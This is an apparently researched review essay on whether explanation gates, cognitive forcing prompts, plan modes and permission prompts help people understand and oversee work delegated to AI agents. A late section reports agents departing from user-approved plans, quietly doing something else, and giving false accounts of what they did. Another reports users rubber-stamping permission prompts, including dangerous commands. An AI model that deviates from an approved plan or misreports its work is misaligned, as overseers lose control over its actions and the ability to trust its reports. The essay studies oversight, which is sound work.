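Suppose the analyst has a 1 in 10 chance of having to repair the refund script alone, and that failing would lose her company an eight-hour day. Multiplying the two gives 48 minutes, so the gate would save barely more time than it takes on the central estimate and would waste time on the pessimistic one. Her actual chance of having to work alone is probably much lower, because on 2 July she could ask the agent to find the fault. As agents become more reliable at repairs, *p* falls and the gate becomes harder to justify on these grounds.

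The calculation also assumes that the benefit lasts until someone needs it. If half of it had faded by 2 July, the break-even value would double to about 85 minutes. The added time is also uncertain, by about six minutes either way.

A company could make the gate more likely to be worthwhile by using it less often. Participants spent about 2.5 extra minutes each time they encountered it. If the analyst had to explain only the lookup, and still got the full benefit when repairing it, the break-even value would fall to between 6 and 7 minutes. But someone would have to know in advance that the lookup was the part worth explaining.

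### Supplying the explanation instead

Six people in the unrestricted group repaired the fault without a gate. They had asked the AI for explanations an average of 4.2 times, compared with 0.4 times for the twenty who failed. Sankaranarayanan describes the successful people as treating the AI like a consultant and the others as treating it like a contractor. A student in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) went further and rewrote AI code to be sure of understanding it before using it. As in the experiments without requirements, these people chose their own habits, so something other than the habits may explain the difference in results.

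If reading explanations is enough, a company could have the agent write them instead of asking people to. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025), which covers 31 studies from 2022 to 2024, reports a test of AI-supplied explanations from *Ivie* (Yan and colleagues, 2024). Thirty-two programmers, most of them graduate students, did two five-minute tasks with AI-suggested code. For one task, the Ivie tool placed short explanations directly beneath the parts of the code they described. For the other, the programmers could ask a chatbot. They then answered 20 yes/no questions about the main instruction in the code, and got 90.2 per cent right after using Ivie and 65.0 per cent after using the chatbot. They also found Ivie less mentally demanding.

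This result is now mainly of historical interest because both tools ran on GPT-3.5. It also doesn't show that giving people explanations works better than making them write their own, because nobody had to write any. The chatbot gave explanations too, but they were longer and people had to ask for them. People answered the questions in the same session, and in a sample of 12 programmers, 83 per cent of the correct answers matched Ivie's wording exactly. Remembering a label would often have been enough to answer correctly, and that takes far less understanding than repairing an application.

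Another tool in the review, GILT, explained whatever code a programmer highlighted. People completed more of their tasks with it than with a search engine, but only the professionals clearly benefited. By contrast, Kalyuga's trainees learned most from worked examples when they were beginners. The results may differ because one study measured tasks completed and the other measured learning. Professionals may be better at using an explanation immediately, even if beginners have more to learn from it.

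Only a few experiments come close to comparing explanations people are given with explanations they have to produce. In the Kazemitabaar experiments, students who typed out each step did no better later than students who were given explanations to read. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) had more encouraging results and comes closest to replicating the gate. In that experiment, 85 people, most of them students, used an AI to learn an academic concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle. One group received full answers. Another had to explain each answer back to the AI, which gave feedback and could ask them to try again. A third group got hints and had to work through the problem step by step.

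| Compared with receiving full answers | Advantage on the concept (standard deviations) | Advantage on the puzzle (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the answer back | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Working through hints | 0.56 | 1.14 |

The advantages of explaining were slightly larger than the average in earlier research on self-explanation. But after correction for multiple comparisons, only the advantage for hints on the puzzle was statistically significant. The explainers also saw shorter answers than the comparison group and could generate summaries and quizzes, so some of their advantage may have come from these differences. Participants took the test right after each task.

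Explaining seemed to make people less overconfident, as research on the illusion of explanatory depth would predict. Those who received full answers rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 on it. Those who explained rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, and scored 2.36.

Asking people for an explanation can also work alongside giving them one. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), 97 graduate students wrote hints for correcting faulty code. Some wrote alone, some could ask an AI for help at any time, and some wrote a hint alone, then revised it after seeing the AI's. The last group wrote the best hints, and this arrangement helped students identify mistakes that they struggled to find without AI. Unlike participants at the gate, these students were explaining code that was already wrong, as the analyst would have been. This suggests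 that she should explain the lookup herself before reading the agent's explanation and looking for differences. However, the researchers judged the finished hints, so the benefit may not extend to what students could do later without AI.

### Professionals

No published trial seems to have required experienced developers to explain an AI's code before using it. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that they might gain nothing from this requirement, since they already understand how such code usually works. There is also little older research to draw on. Oertel and colleagues checked a survey of 95 experiments on understanding code and found none that tested people on code they had written themselves.

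Experience doesn't guarantee that people understand what they deliver. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ten experienced developers working with GitHub Copilot. One produced code that passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another's code passed only 31 tests but its developer explained it well. For the other eight, understanding matched performance. Requiring an explanation before the code could be used would have stopped the first developer, but the study was too small, and had no comparison group, to show whether that developer would have learned anything from the requirement.

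Some employers have added checks on code changes without waiting for a trial. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming by prompting an AI, Amazon ran a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Two people had to review each change, which also had to be formally documented and approved. This limits the extra work to systems where a failure would be expensive, which is consistent with the break-even calculation. But the documentation need not explain the change in the developer's own words, and an AI can write it.

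### When an AI writes the explanation

The gate has the same problem, because participants could have asked the AI beside their code to write the explanation, and a good AI-written explanation would presumably have earned a 3. To protect privacy, the plug-in recorded each explanation's length and score but not its text, so nobody can check whether the accepted explanations were in the participants' own words. The many restatements suggest that people often wrote their own, since an AI would probably have done better, but someone who failed once could have used the AI for the next attempt.

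Sankaranarayanan recruited 53 of the 78 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT weekly to the 712,930 submissions they had made across more than 127,000 studies. Of these workers, 68 per cent had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but they had used it for only 1 per cent of their submissions. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of those AI-assisted submissions. The true rates of AI use may be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have.

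People seem more tempted to use AI when a task involves writing. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a survey from summer 2024 in which about a third of Prolific participants had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that some participants pasted in text that probably came from an outside AI, although the instructions forbade it. These findings are compatible with the 1 per cent figure, which covers every kind of study, including many that require only clicks. An explanation gate gives people both a writing task and a reason to hurry, so the rate there would probably be higher than 1 per cent.

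People also have little to lose by submitting an AI's answer as their own. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions and a researcher had then decided whether to pay. The workers were paid for all 60. An office gate might be enforced no more strictly. If the analyst can paste the agent's explanation into the box, she can pass the gate without thinking about the lookup, and her company will have a record that makes her appear to understand it.

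Some universities avoid this by questioning students about their code under supervision. In *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026), the teachers of a data visualisation course had students explain their code in regular conversations. The teachers felt that this helped the students understand the code, but they had no comparison group. Talking to every student also takes a lot of time in a large course, which is why some researchers have had an AI ask the questions.

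*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes such a system in an operating systems course with 247 students. Students could use AI to write their programs, but then had to type answers to three questions about particular lines of their code in a recorded room. An AI examiner adjusted the difficulty of the questions based on their answers. Each student had 16 minutes, and the average cost of the AI was at most $1.37 per sitting.

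Examination scores were almost uncorrelated with the quality of the code (−0.07) but moderately correlated with students' average grades (0.42). A good program was therefore poor evidence that its author could explain it. Sarne and colleagues did not check the AI's marks against human examiners' marks, and without an unexamined group for comparison, they could not tell whether expecting the questions made students study their code more closely. But their method does make it much harder to submit someone else's explanation. The analyst's company could similarly ask her three questions about the refund script, with the code on the screen and the agent switched off, which would take about as much time as the gate added.

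## Experiments on questions asked at the moment of approval

Sixteen minutes of questioning is too long for most approvals. A quicker option is to interrupt people just before they accept what the AI proposes. When the analyst was about to click "approve" on 10 June, the tool could have asked her what assumptions the plan relied on, or made her commit to her own figure before showing its total. An interface step that makes a person reason about a decision before going on is called a cognitive forcing function.

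### From diagnosis to AI advice

The idea comes from emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could prevent many of them by learning to monitor their own reasoning. A doctor who settles on the first diagnosis that fits may know what else could cause the symptoms but not consider it. In a later review, Croskerry (2013) still treated forcing functions as an important way to reduce bias.

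In a hospital, a forcing function might be a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or an instruction to rule out one alternative before going on. The usual rationale is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, habitual kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Fast judgments are right so often that people seldom check them. Training is meant to change this habit in advance, whereas a forcing function interrupts it at the moment of decision.

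This rationale assumes that people already have the knowledge they need and just aren't using it. That is a reasonable assumption for an experienced doctor but only partly true of the analyst. A well-timed question might have made her apply her rule that each refund counts once, but she could not have learned from it how the lookup worked.

### Wrong advice about meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied forcing functions to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar the flavour would be. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

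Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they either chose their own answer first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the picture, or had to click a button if they wanted the advice. None of these designs required people to articulate anything, since even those who answered first chose from a list.

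| | No AI (%) | Advice shown at once (%) | Forcing designs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person followed it to the wrong ingredient | – | 64 | 48 |
| AI wrong: person found the right ingredient to remove | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| AI wrong: whole swap right | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| All meals: whole swap right | 17 | 35 | 33 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong AI output, from 64 to 48 per cent when people chose which ingredient to remove. For the whole swap, including the replacement ingredient, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which could easily be chance. People without AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong.

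Across all the meals, the forcing designs did not improve accuracy. If people had rejected more bad advice and accepted just as much good advice, their overall scores should have gone up. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply a score *x* for the other three-quarters:

0.75*x* + 0.25 × 3 = 35 when the advice appeared at once, so *x* is about 46 per cent

0.75*x* + 0.25 × 9 = 33 with a forcing design, so *x* is about 41 per cent

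This is a rough calculation, and the 5-point drop may be noise. But it is consistent with the forcing designs making people somewhat less inclined to follow the AI in general, whether or not they also made people better at telling good advice from bad.

The three designs did not differ reliably, though the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences. Waiting 30 seconds seemed to work about as well as committing to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to use the wait to form their own guess. In the statistics blog post *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, Jessica (2022) suggests treating the effect of such interruptions as an estimate of what attention alone achieves, against which researchers can judge more elaborate designs. By that standard, making the analyst write a reason for approval would be worth the trouble only if it did more than a short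 delay.

The researchers also describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, though the evidence is less direct than that suggests. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the differences in how much they liked and trusted them were small enough to be chance. The trade-off is clearer in the correlations. When the AI was wrong, the people who did best tended to like and trust the system least. This could mean effective designs are unpleasant, but people who have noticed an AI's mistakes also have good reason to trust it less.

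### Who benefits

Psychologists call how much a person enjoys effortful thinking "need for cognition". Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split their participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of correct swaps from 2 to 11 per cent among the higher scorers and from 3 to 6 per cent among the lower scorers. Only the first gain was statistically reliable. The researchers concluded that forcing designs might widen the gap between people who are already good at such tasks and those who are not.

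The two halves differed much less on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove. The share of right answers rose from 8 to 29 per cent among the keener thinkers and from 9 to 26 per cent among the others, and both gains were reliable. A forcing function may get almost anyone to notice that something is wrong with the AI's advice, while finding the best alternative may depend more on ability or persistence.

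The keener thinkers also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than ordinary advice, while the others rated the two about the same. If an office let people switch off the interruption, the users who gain most from it might therefore do so. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to change the decision, which would also limit the annoyance.

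### What later studies added

Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. The AI suggested an answer and gave a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on the AI's wrong answers compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. The memory experiments might have led one to expect the opposite, since filling a gap there helped people more than reading the complete text.

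One reason may be that a full explanation made the answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. In research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people had to find the exit from a maze with an AI's help, and turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. Following written directions through a maze is nearly as much work as solving it. A line-by-line account of the refund query would also be laborious to check, but the analyst could compare the May total with the payment provider's statement in a minute.

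Forcing functions also fail in some settings. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made people more biased towards the machine's answer. An employer therefore can't use the 2021 result about meals to predict what will happen when staff approve database queries.

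Very few of these designs make people write anything. *ai help me think but for myself* tested one that does, ExtendAI, in which people making investment decisions wrote out their reasoning and the AI built on it. Compared with an AI that simply made recommendations, ExtendAI fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but it took more effort and gave people fewer new ideas. In the analyst's case, she would write her reason for approving and the agent would respond to it. Her reason was that the report was low-risk and May looked normal, so an AI that built only on that reasoning might never have got to the lookup.

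### Questions about an AI's plan

A person using an agent's plan mode has to judge a method rather than a single answer. An experiment published in January 2026 tested forcing questions in this situation. Its 214 participants each reviewed five plans and the drafts an AI had written from them, including an analysis of product reviews and a tidied-up set of council minutes. Three plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

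People first looked over the work and rated how ready it was. They then answered one or both of the questions below, or just clicked "Proceed". Afterward, they rated the work again and wrote comments, which the researchers used to judge whether each person had noticed the error.

- The assumptions prompt had people pick at least one step of the plan and identify what the AI had taken for granted in it. They could choose from suggested answers or write their own.
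- The what-if prompt had them pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed.

The two prompts would probably get very different answers about the refund report. The first step of the imagined plan was "Match refunds to order items to get the category". Asked what this assumes, the analyst might say that each refund belongs to one item, which is very close to the fault. Asked what would happen if the step failed, she might say that the report would have no categories, which is true but wouldn't help her judge whether the step is right. The researchers suggest that assumptions are easier to find because they are part of the plan's steps, whereas a what-if question requires people to imagine a chain of consequences.

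The results partly support this. The rate of overreliance was lowest among people who answered the assumptions prompt and highest among those who answered the what-if prompt, and the difference between these two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008). No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions prompt and no prompt.

In their abstract, the researchers nevertheless credit the assumptions prompt with reducing overreliance most effectively. That claim requires evidence that people do better with the prompt than without it, which the experiment did not establish. The only reliable comparison was with the what-if prompt, whose users accepted more faulty work than people who had no prompt. The gap between the two prompts could therefore have arisen partly because the what-if prompt distracted people. With 45 people answering the assumptions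 prompt and 60 having no prompt, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

The researchers then ran a second analysis that adjusted for the tasks and for people's thinking styles and experience with AI. It makes the picture more confusing. The outcome was accuracy, which counts both noticing errors and recognising that a sound plan has none:

| Prompt | Accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after adjustment, as published (%) |
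|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Highest | 33 |
| Both | Second | 42 |
| None | Third | 52 |
| What-if | Lowest | 58 |

As published, the adjusted analysis shows that the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of a correct judgment compared with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, 95 per cent interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken literally, this result contradicts the abstract.

A likelier explanation is that the analysis predicted wrong judgments and the results were labelled the wrong way round. The adjustment reversed the whole ranking, which would be surprising in an experiment that assigned people to the prompts in rotation. It also reversed the difference between tasks, so that people who were less accurate on plans with errors before adjustment appear more accurate on them afterwards. Yet the researchers describe the adjusted figures as consistent with the unadjusted ones, and at one point interpret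 the low figure for the assumptions prompt as fewer mistakes. If the labels were reversed, people with the assumptions prompt were right about 67 per cent of the time and people with no prompt about 48 per cent.

That would favor the assumptions prompt, but the published figures can't confirm it. Separate comparisons in the same analysis showed no reliable difference between the assumptions prompt and no prompt (p = 0.33). And because accuracy combines two kinds of judgment, even a corrected result would not show that people accepted faulty work less often. For now, asking about assumptions looks more promising than asking what-if questions, but it is not yet known whether it works better than asking nothing.

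People's opinions again did not match the results. They rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, but it did not reliably reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, one had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. The assumptions prompt led this person to return to a step in the plan, where they saw that the AI had assumed it had information nobody had supplied. The prompt is meant to work this way, but an interview can't show how often it does.

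An AI also wrote the suggested answers to the assumptions prompt. Choosing one doesn't count as articulation, and it limits what the prompt can reveal. If the refund agent had detected that its plan assumed one product per order, it could have listed that assumption, but it could also have fixed the plan. The analyst would be most likely to find an assumption the agent had missed if she had to write her own answer.

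### Rejecting a wrong answer without understanding it

Measures of overreliance show whether a person accepts a wrong answer at the time, but they reveal little about what the person will be able to recall, explain or repair later. Suppose a forcing question had made the analyst hesitate on 10 June and hold the report back. This would count as a success in an experiment on overreliance, whatever her reason. She might have realised that the lookup repeated some refunds, or she might just have remembered that the agent had made a mistake the week before. The company would avoid a wrong report either way, but she would know something about the script only in the first case.

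Conversely, an analyst who understands the script thoroughly may approve a faulty change to it at the end of a long day. A forcing function could prevent that by making her use the knowledge she already has. Croskerry's strategies were designed for this situation, which involves no learning.

People's results with the AI can also be a misleading measure of what they can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Their performance with the AI overestimated their later performance without it. People asked less often when asking was made more burdensome, much as they do when the on-demand design makes them press a button. That drop shows a change in how they used the AI, but only the puzzles they solved alone afterwards could show whether they had become more skilled.

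*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats accurate decisions and learning as separate goals. Its system chooses among four kinds of AI help based on the goal, the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. Separating the goals makes sense only if the help that produces the best decisions can differ from the help that teaches people most, and a set of experiments from 2022 suggests that it can.

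### When people learned

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, with different meals each time. The first question tested what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

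Learning was the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved between the first and third questions:

(score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

Someone who went from 50 to 75 per cent correct would score 0.5. For people who got worse, the researchers divided the drop by the earlier score instead. They measured the immediate benefit of the help the same way, using the second question.

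Every participant answered some questions with the AI and others without it. After questions answered without the AI, the feedback showed either just whether the answer was right or the explanation as well.

| AI help on the second question | People | Immediate benefit | Learning with AI | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning when also given the explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
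| Recommendation and explanation together | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation reliably taught them more than being told whether they were right. To use an explanation such as "avocados are a source of fat", people had to look for the avocado and draw their own conclusion. When the AI also supplied the answer, they could follow it without thinking about why it was right. A replication with at least 270 new participants gave the same result.

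The middle row is the most relevant to forcing functions. Deciding first was one of the three designs that reduced overreliance in the 2021 experiment, but here it produced no measurable learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may make people reflect on what they already know and stick to their own judgment more often, without making them combine that knowledge with information from the AI. If so, a design can improve people's reliance on AI without improving their understanding.

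Yet people in the same experiment learned a lot when they answered alone and then received the explanation as feedback. The decide-first design gave people nearly the same information in nearly the same order. One difference was that people found out for certain from the feedback whether they were right, while the AI's advice came with a warning that it was sometimes wrong. They may have treated the feedback as a correction and the advice as an opinion they could ignore. This fits the earlier evidence that guessing helps people learn when the right answer follows. The finding is hard to apply to delegated work, where often nobody knows the right answer at the moment of approval.

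The simulated AI in these experiments was always right, so they can't show whether giving an explanation without a recommendation protects people when the AI is wrong. The experiments tested learning only within the same short session. The three kinds of AI help were in separate experiments with different mixes of paid and unpaid participants, so it is safer to compare each kind with other results from the same experiment than with the other two kinds. On the explanation-only questions, green arrows pointed to the explanation, while in the other designs they pointed to the answer, which may have affected what people read.

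Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, mattered here as well. Among people given only an explanation, those with a higher need for cognition learned more (0.388) than the others (0.255). The two groups did not differ reliably when the explanation came as ordinary feedback. Removing recommendations to make staff think would probably help some of them much more than others.

For the refund report, an agent that explained without recommending might show the analyst that its lookup returns three rows for an order with three products, then leave her to decide whether the report was ready to schedule. She would have to connect that fact with her rule that each refund counts once. She would not have to write anything, so this result supports making people draw their own conclusions more than making them put those conclusions into words. This approach also depends on the agent mentioning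 the three rows. An agent that hadn't noticed the problem might explain only that it had matched refunds to products.

### Better explanations and good examples

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave different explanations for the same recommendation. They asked 628 people to choose exercises for fictional characters, including a retired woman of 62 who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. A contrastive explanation named resistance training as the exercise many people would choose, then explained why pilates was better for flexibility.

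People who received contrastive explanations improved their own decision-making more than people who received ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were just as accurate. Another group had to choose an exercise before the AI compared its recommendation with their choice. As with the meals, committing to an answer first did not measurably improve learning, even though the AI no longer had to guess what people were thinking. This group's accuracy also did not differ reliably from that of people who got the contrast straight away, and they felt less competent and less in control.

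In a contrastive explanation of the refund script, the agent might have written that many people would add up the matched rows, but that this counts some refunds more than once. An agent that could write this would presumably not have made the mistake. The method is therefore better suited to teaching people what an AI already does well than to helping them catch its mistakes.

People can also learn from an AI that gives them everything. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants practised diagnosing cancer on 15 cases and then continued without AI. Their average accuracy on the later cases depended on the help they had received:

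| Help during the first 15 cases | Accuracy afterwards without AI (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8 |
| Highlighted nodules and a probability of cancer | 82.4 |
| Full assistance | 87.7 |

Participants received help without having to explain anything first, and those who received the most help did best. This seems to conflict with the first nutrition experiment, in which people learned no more from a recommendation and explanation than from hearing whether they were right. Practice may explain some of the difference. Participants in the cancer experiment saw 15 cases of the same kind with the AI's assessment, which gave them a chance to learn the pattern, while those in the nutrition experiment received help with each fact only once.

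The result also resembles the earlier finding that beginners learn well from worked examples. If the analyst approved 15 well-made reports a month, each clearly showing its method, she might learn to read such queries without a forcing question. Someone who delegates one unfamiliar report and doesn't look at it again for three weeks has no such series to learn from.

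## Plans, checkpoints and approval prompts in working agents

Commercial agents consult their users at several points, mainly so users can steer the work and stop dangerous actions. Whether this also helps users understand the work depends partly on who puts it into words, the user or the agent.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, compared the plan modes of five agents as of June 2026. Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and the agent mode of VS Code write software, and Shortcut AI works on spreadsheets. While planning, all five can read the user's files but not change them. They ask clarifying questions and propose a plan, and the user decides when to leave plan mode. Once the work starts, many agents also ask permission for individual actions. By default, for example, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude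 Code auto mode*).

If the analyst had used such an agent for her refund report, she would have gone through these steps:

| Moment | What she does | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Types what she wants | Hers |
| Clarifying questions | Types answers (VS Code, Cline, Shortcut AI) or picks from options (Claude Code, Cursor) | Hers if she types, the agent's if she picks |
| Plan | Reads it, then approves it or asks for changes | The agent's, apart from any changes she asks for |
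| Permission prompt | Allows or refuses one action | The agent's |
| Review | Looks at the result, then accepts it or sends it back | The agent's, apart from any correction |

With Claude Code or Cursor, a user could type one sentence to request a report and do everything else by clicking. Her clicks might still improve the report. If the agent asked whether to count refunds by the date of the refund or the date of the sale, she would probably pick the right one. But the agent would have supplied the question and both answers, and she would only have recognised the better one.

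### Whether people use the plan

Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft also built a plan mode for Excel and tried it on 24 people who regularly used spreadsheets. Each person did one task in plan mode and a similar one with the same agent acting immediately. Half made a personal budget and a schedule, and the others used large datasets to choose a film and plan a holiday. In this version, people typed their answers to the agent's questions and could skip any they didn't care about.

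The researchers counted the requirements that people stated and noted what had prompted each one:

| Average per task | Plan mode | Acting immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements people volunteered | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Requirements in answer to a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Requirements after seeing the plan | 0.7 | – |
| Requirements after seeing the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Minutes spent | 10.4 | 8.8 |

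People answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, so plan mode got them to put more into words before the work began. But the number of new requirements was almost the same either way (6.5 and 6.4), and the rest of what they said was mostly further detail. People also volunteered about one fewer requirement in plan mode. The questions seem to have partly replaced what people would have said unprompted, so the agent chose more of the topics they thought about.

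They did much less with the plan itself. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan they saw, and only two used the feature for editing steps directly. Yet 14 spoke well of being able to edit or rearrange the steps. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without plan mode, and people were about equally satisfied with them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a feeling of control has value even when people don't exercise it. That may be a good reason to offer plan mode, but the study did not test whether people understood their spreadsheets better. The results also don't show how closely people read the plans, since someone who approved a plan unchanged may have checked every step or barely read it.

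Even people who read the plans carefully might not have learned much from them. The researchers told the agent to keep each plan to seven one-sentence steps and leave out low-level details, so that people could read and edit it easily. The refund plan imagined earlier, "Match refunds to order items to get the category, then sum by month", would fit this format. But the format would leave out the kind of detail that mattered there, which was what happens when an order has three items. Microsoft has since released a plan mode in Excel Copilot based on this research.

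Plan mode also suited some people better than others. The nine who stated the most requirements at the start enjoyed working without it more. One participant said of planning with an AI, "I might as well just do that myself". People who can already specify a task well may get little from an agent's questions, while those who can't may come to depend on them.

### Good plans and plausible ones

An earlier experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), measured how well people judge an agent's plan. In a simulation, 248 people handled six everyday tasks with an agent. About half could edit the agent's plan. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan. Three of the six plans were sound and three had faults. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result, and the researchers counted a judgment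 as correct if the person trusted a plan that deserved full marks or distrusted any other.

| Task | Quality of the AI's plan (out of 5) | Average quality when people could edit it | Correct judgments, range across the four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27 |
| Pay off a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97 |
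| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85 |

Overall, people judged 50 per cent of the plans correctly. They would have scored the same by trusting every plan without reading it, and the table suggests that most of them came close to doing that. Being able to edit the plan did not reliably change how well they judged it, except with the alarms, where it made their judgments worse.

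Editing did help with the currency exchange, where the AI had put two transactions into one step and the agent then carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, compared with 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it. But people also edited correct plans, and on average the plans got slightly worse. The tool's format allowed only one action in each main step, which may have caused some of this damage.

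Checking the work as it happened caught a different kind of error. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could correct each action, 22 or 23 per cent of the trips were correct, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they couldn't. Taking part in planning or execution was more demanding, and across all six tasks neither reliably improved the results.

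The agent ran on GPT-3.5. Current agents write much better plans, so trusting them is safer, but this experiment gives little reason to expect people to spot a wrong plan. It measured trust and results, so it doesn't show what people understood. Someone who had noticed the two transactions in one step would have known something useful about the work, but the experiment didn't test later whether they remembered it.

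### When the agent does something else

A user who thoroughly understands an agent's plan may still misunderstand the result, because agents do not always follow their plans. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 cases and sorted them into 23 categories. In 763 cases, or 11.5 per cent, the agent departed from the expected procedure, which was sometimes a plan the user had approved. In one paraphrased complaint, a user approves the plan and "then it quietly does something else". In another 679 cases, the agent gave a false account of what it had done.

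These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents depart from a plan. People post about failures that annoy or surprise them, and they can only post about those they notice. When Mittal and colleagues described the categories to 73 experienced users, the failures that users considered most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice. The problem may be easing, as the wider group of complaints about agents not following instructions, plans or expected procedures fell from 31 per cent of the total in January 2025 to 21 per cent in June 2026.

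If the agent departed from the plan without reporting it, the analyst's knowledge of the plan would leave her with a false belief about the script. Suppose she had spotted the problem with three-product orders and had the agent add a step to the plan to count each refund once. If the agent then left that step out of the script, she would be more confident in the report than if she had never read the plan, and so less likely to compare its total with the payment provider's. Understanding a plan is useful later only if someone also checks that the agent followed it. One of Mittal's participants now always reviews the changed code before saving it instead of relying on the agent's summary.

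### Clicking "approve"

Permission prompts let people check what an agent is about to do, but people rarely refuse. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 per cent of them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, as they do with other repeated warnings. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which gives users plenty of time to tire of the prompts.

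An approval rate of 97 per cent could still be reasonable, since most commands are safe and routine. How people respond to dangerous commands is a better test. Hyrax, a site for software developers, reports that in such a test by Anthropic, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The share people blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

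Fatigue can explain that fall, but not why people missed five out of six dangerous commands when they had just started. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that the agent had a good reason for them. If they didn't understand the commands, fewer prompts would not help much, because even a well-rested person would be approving commands they couldn't evaluate.

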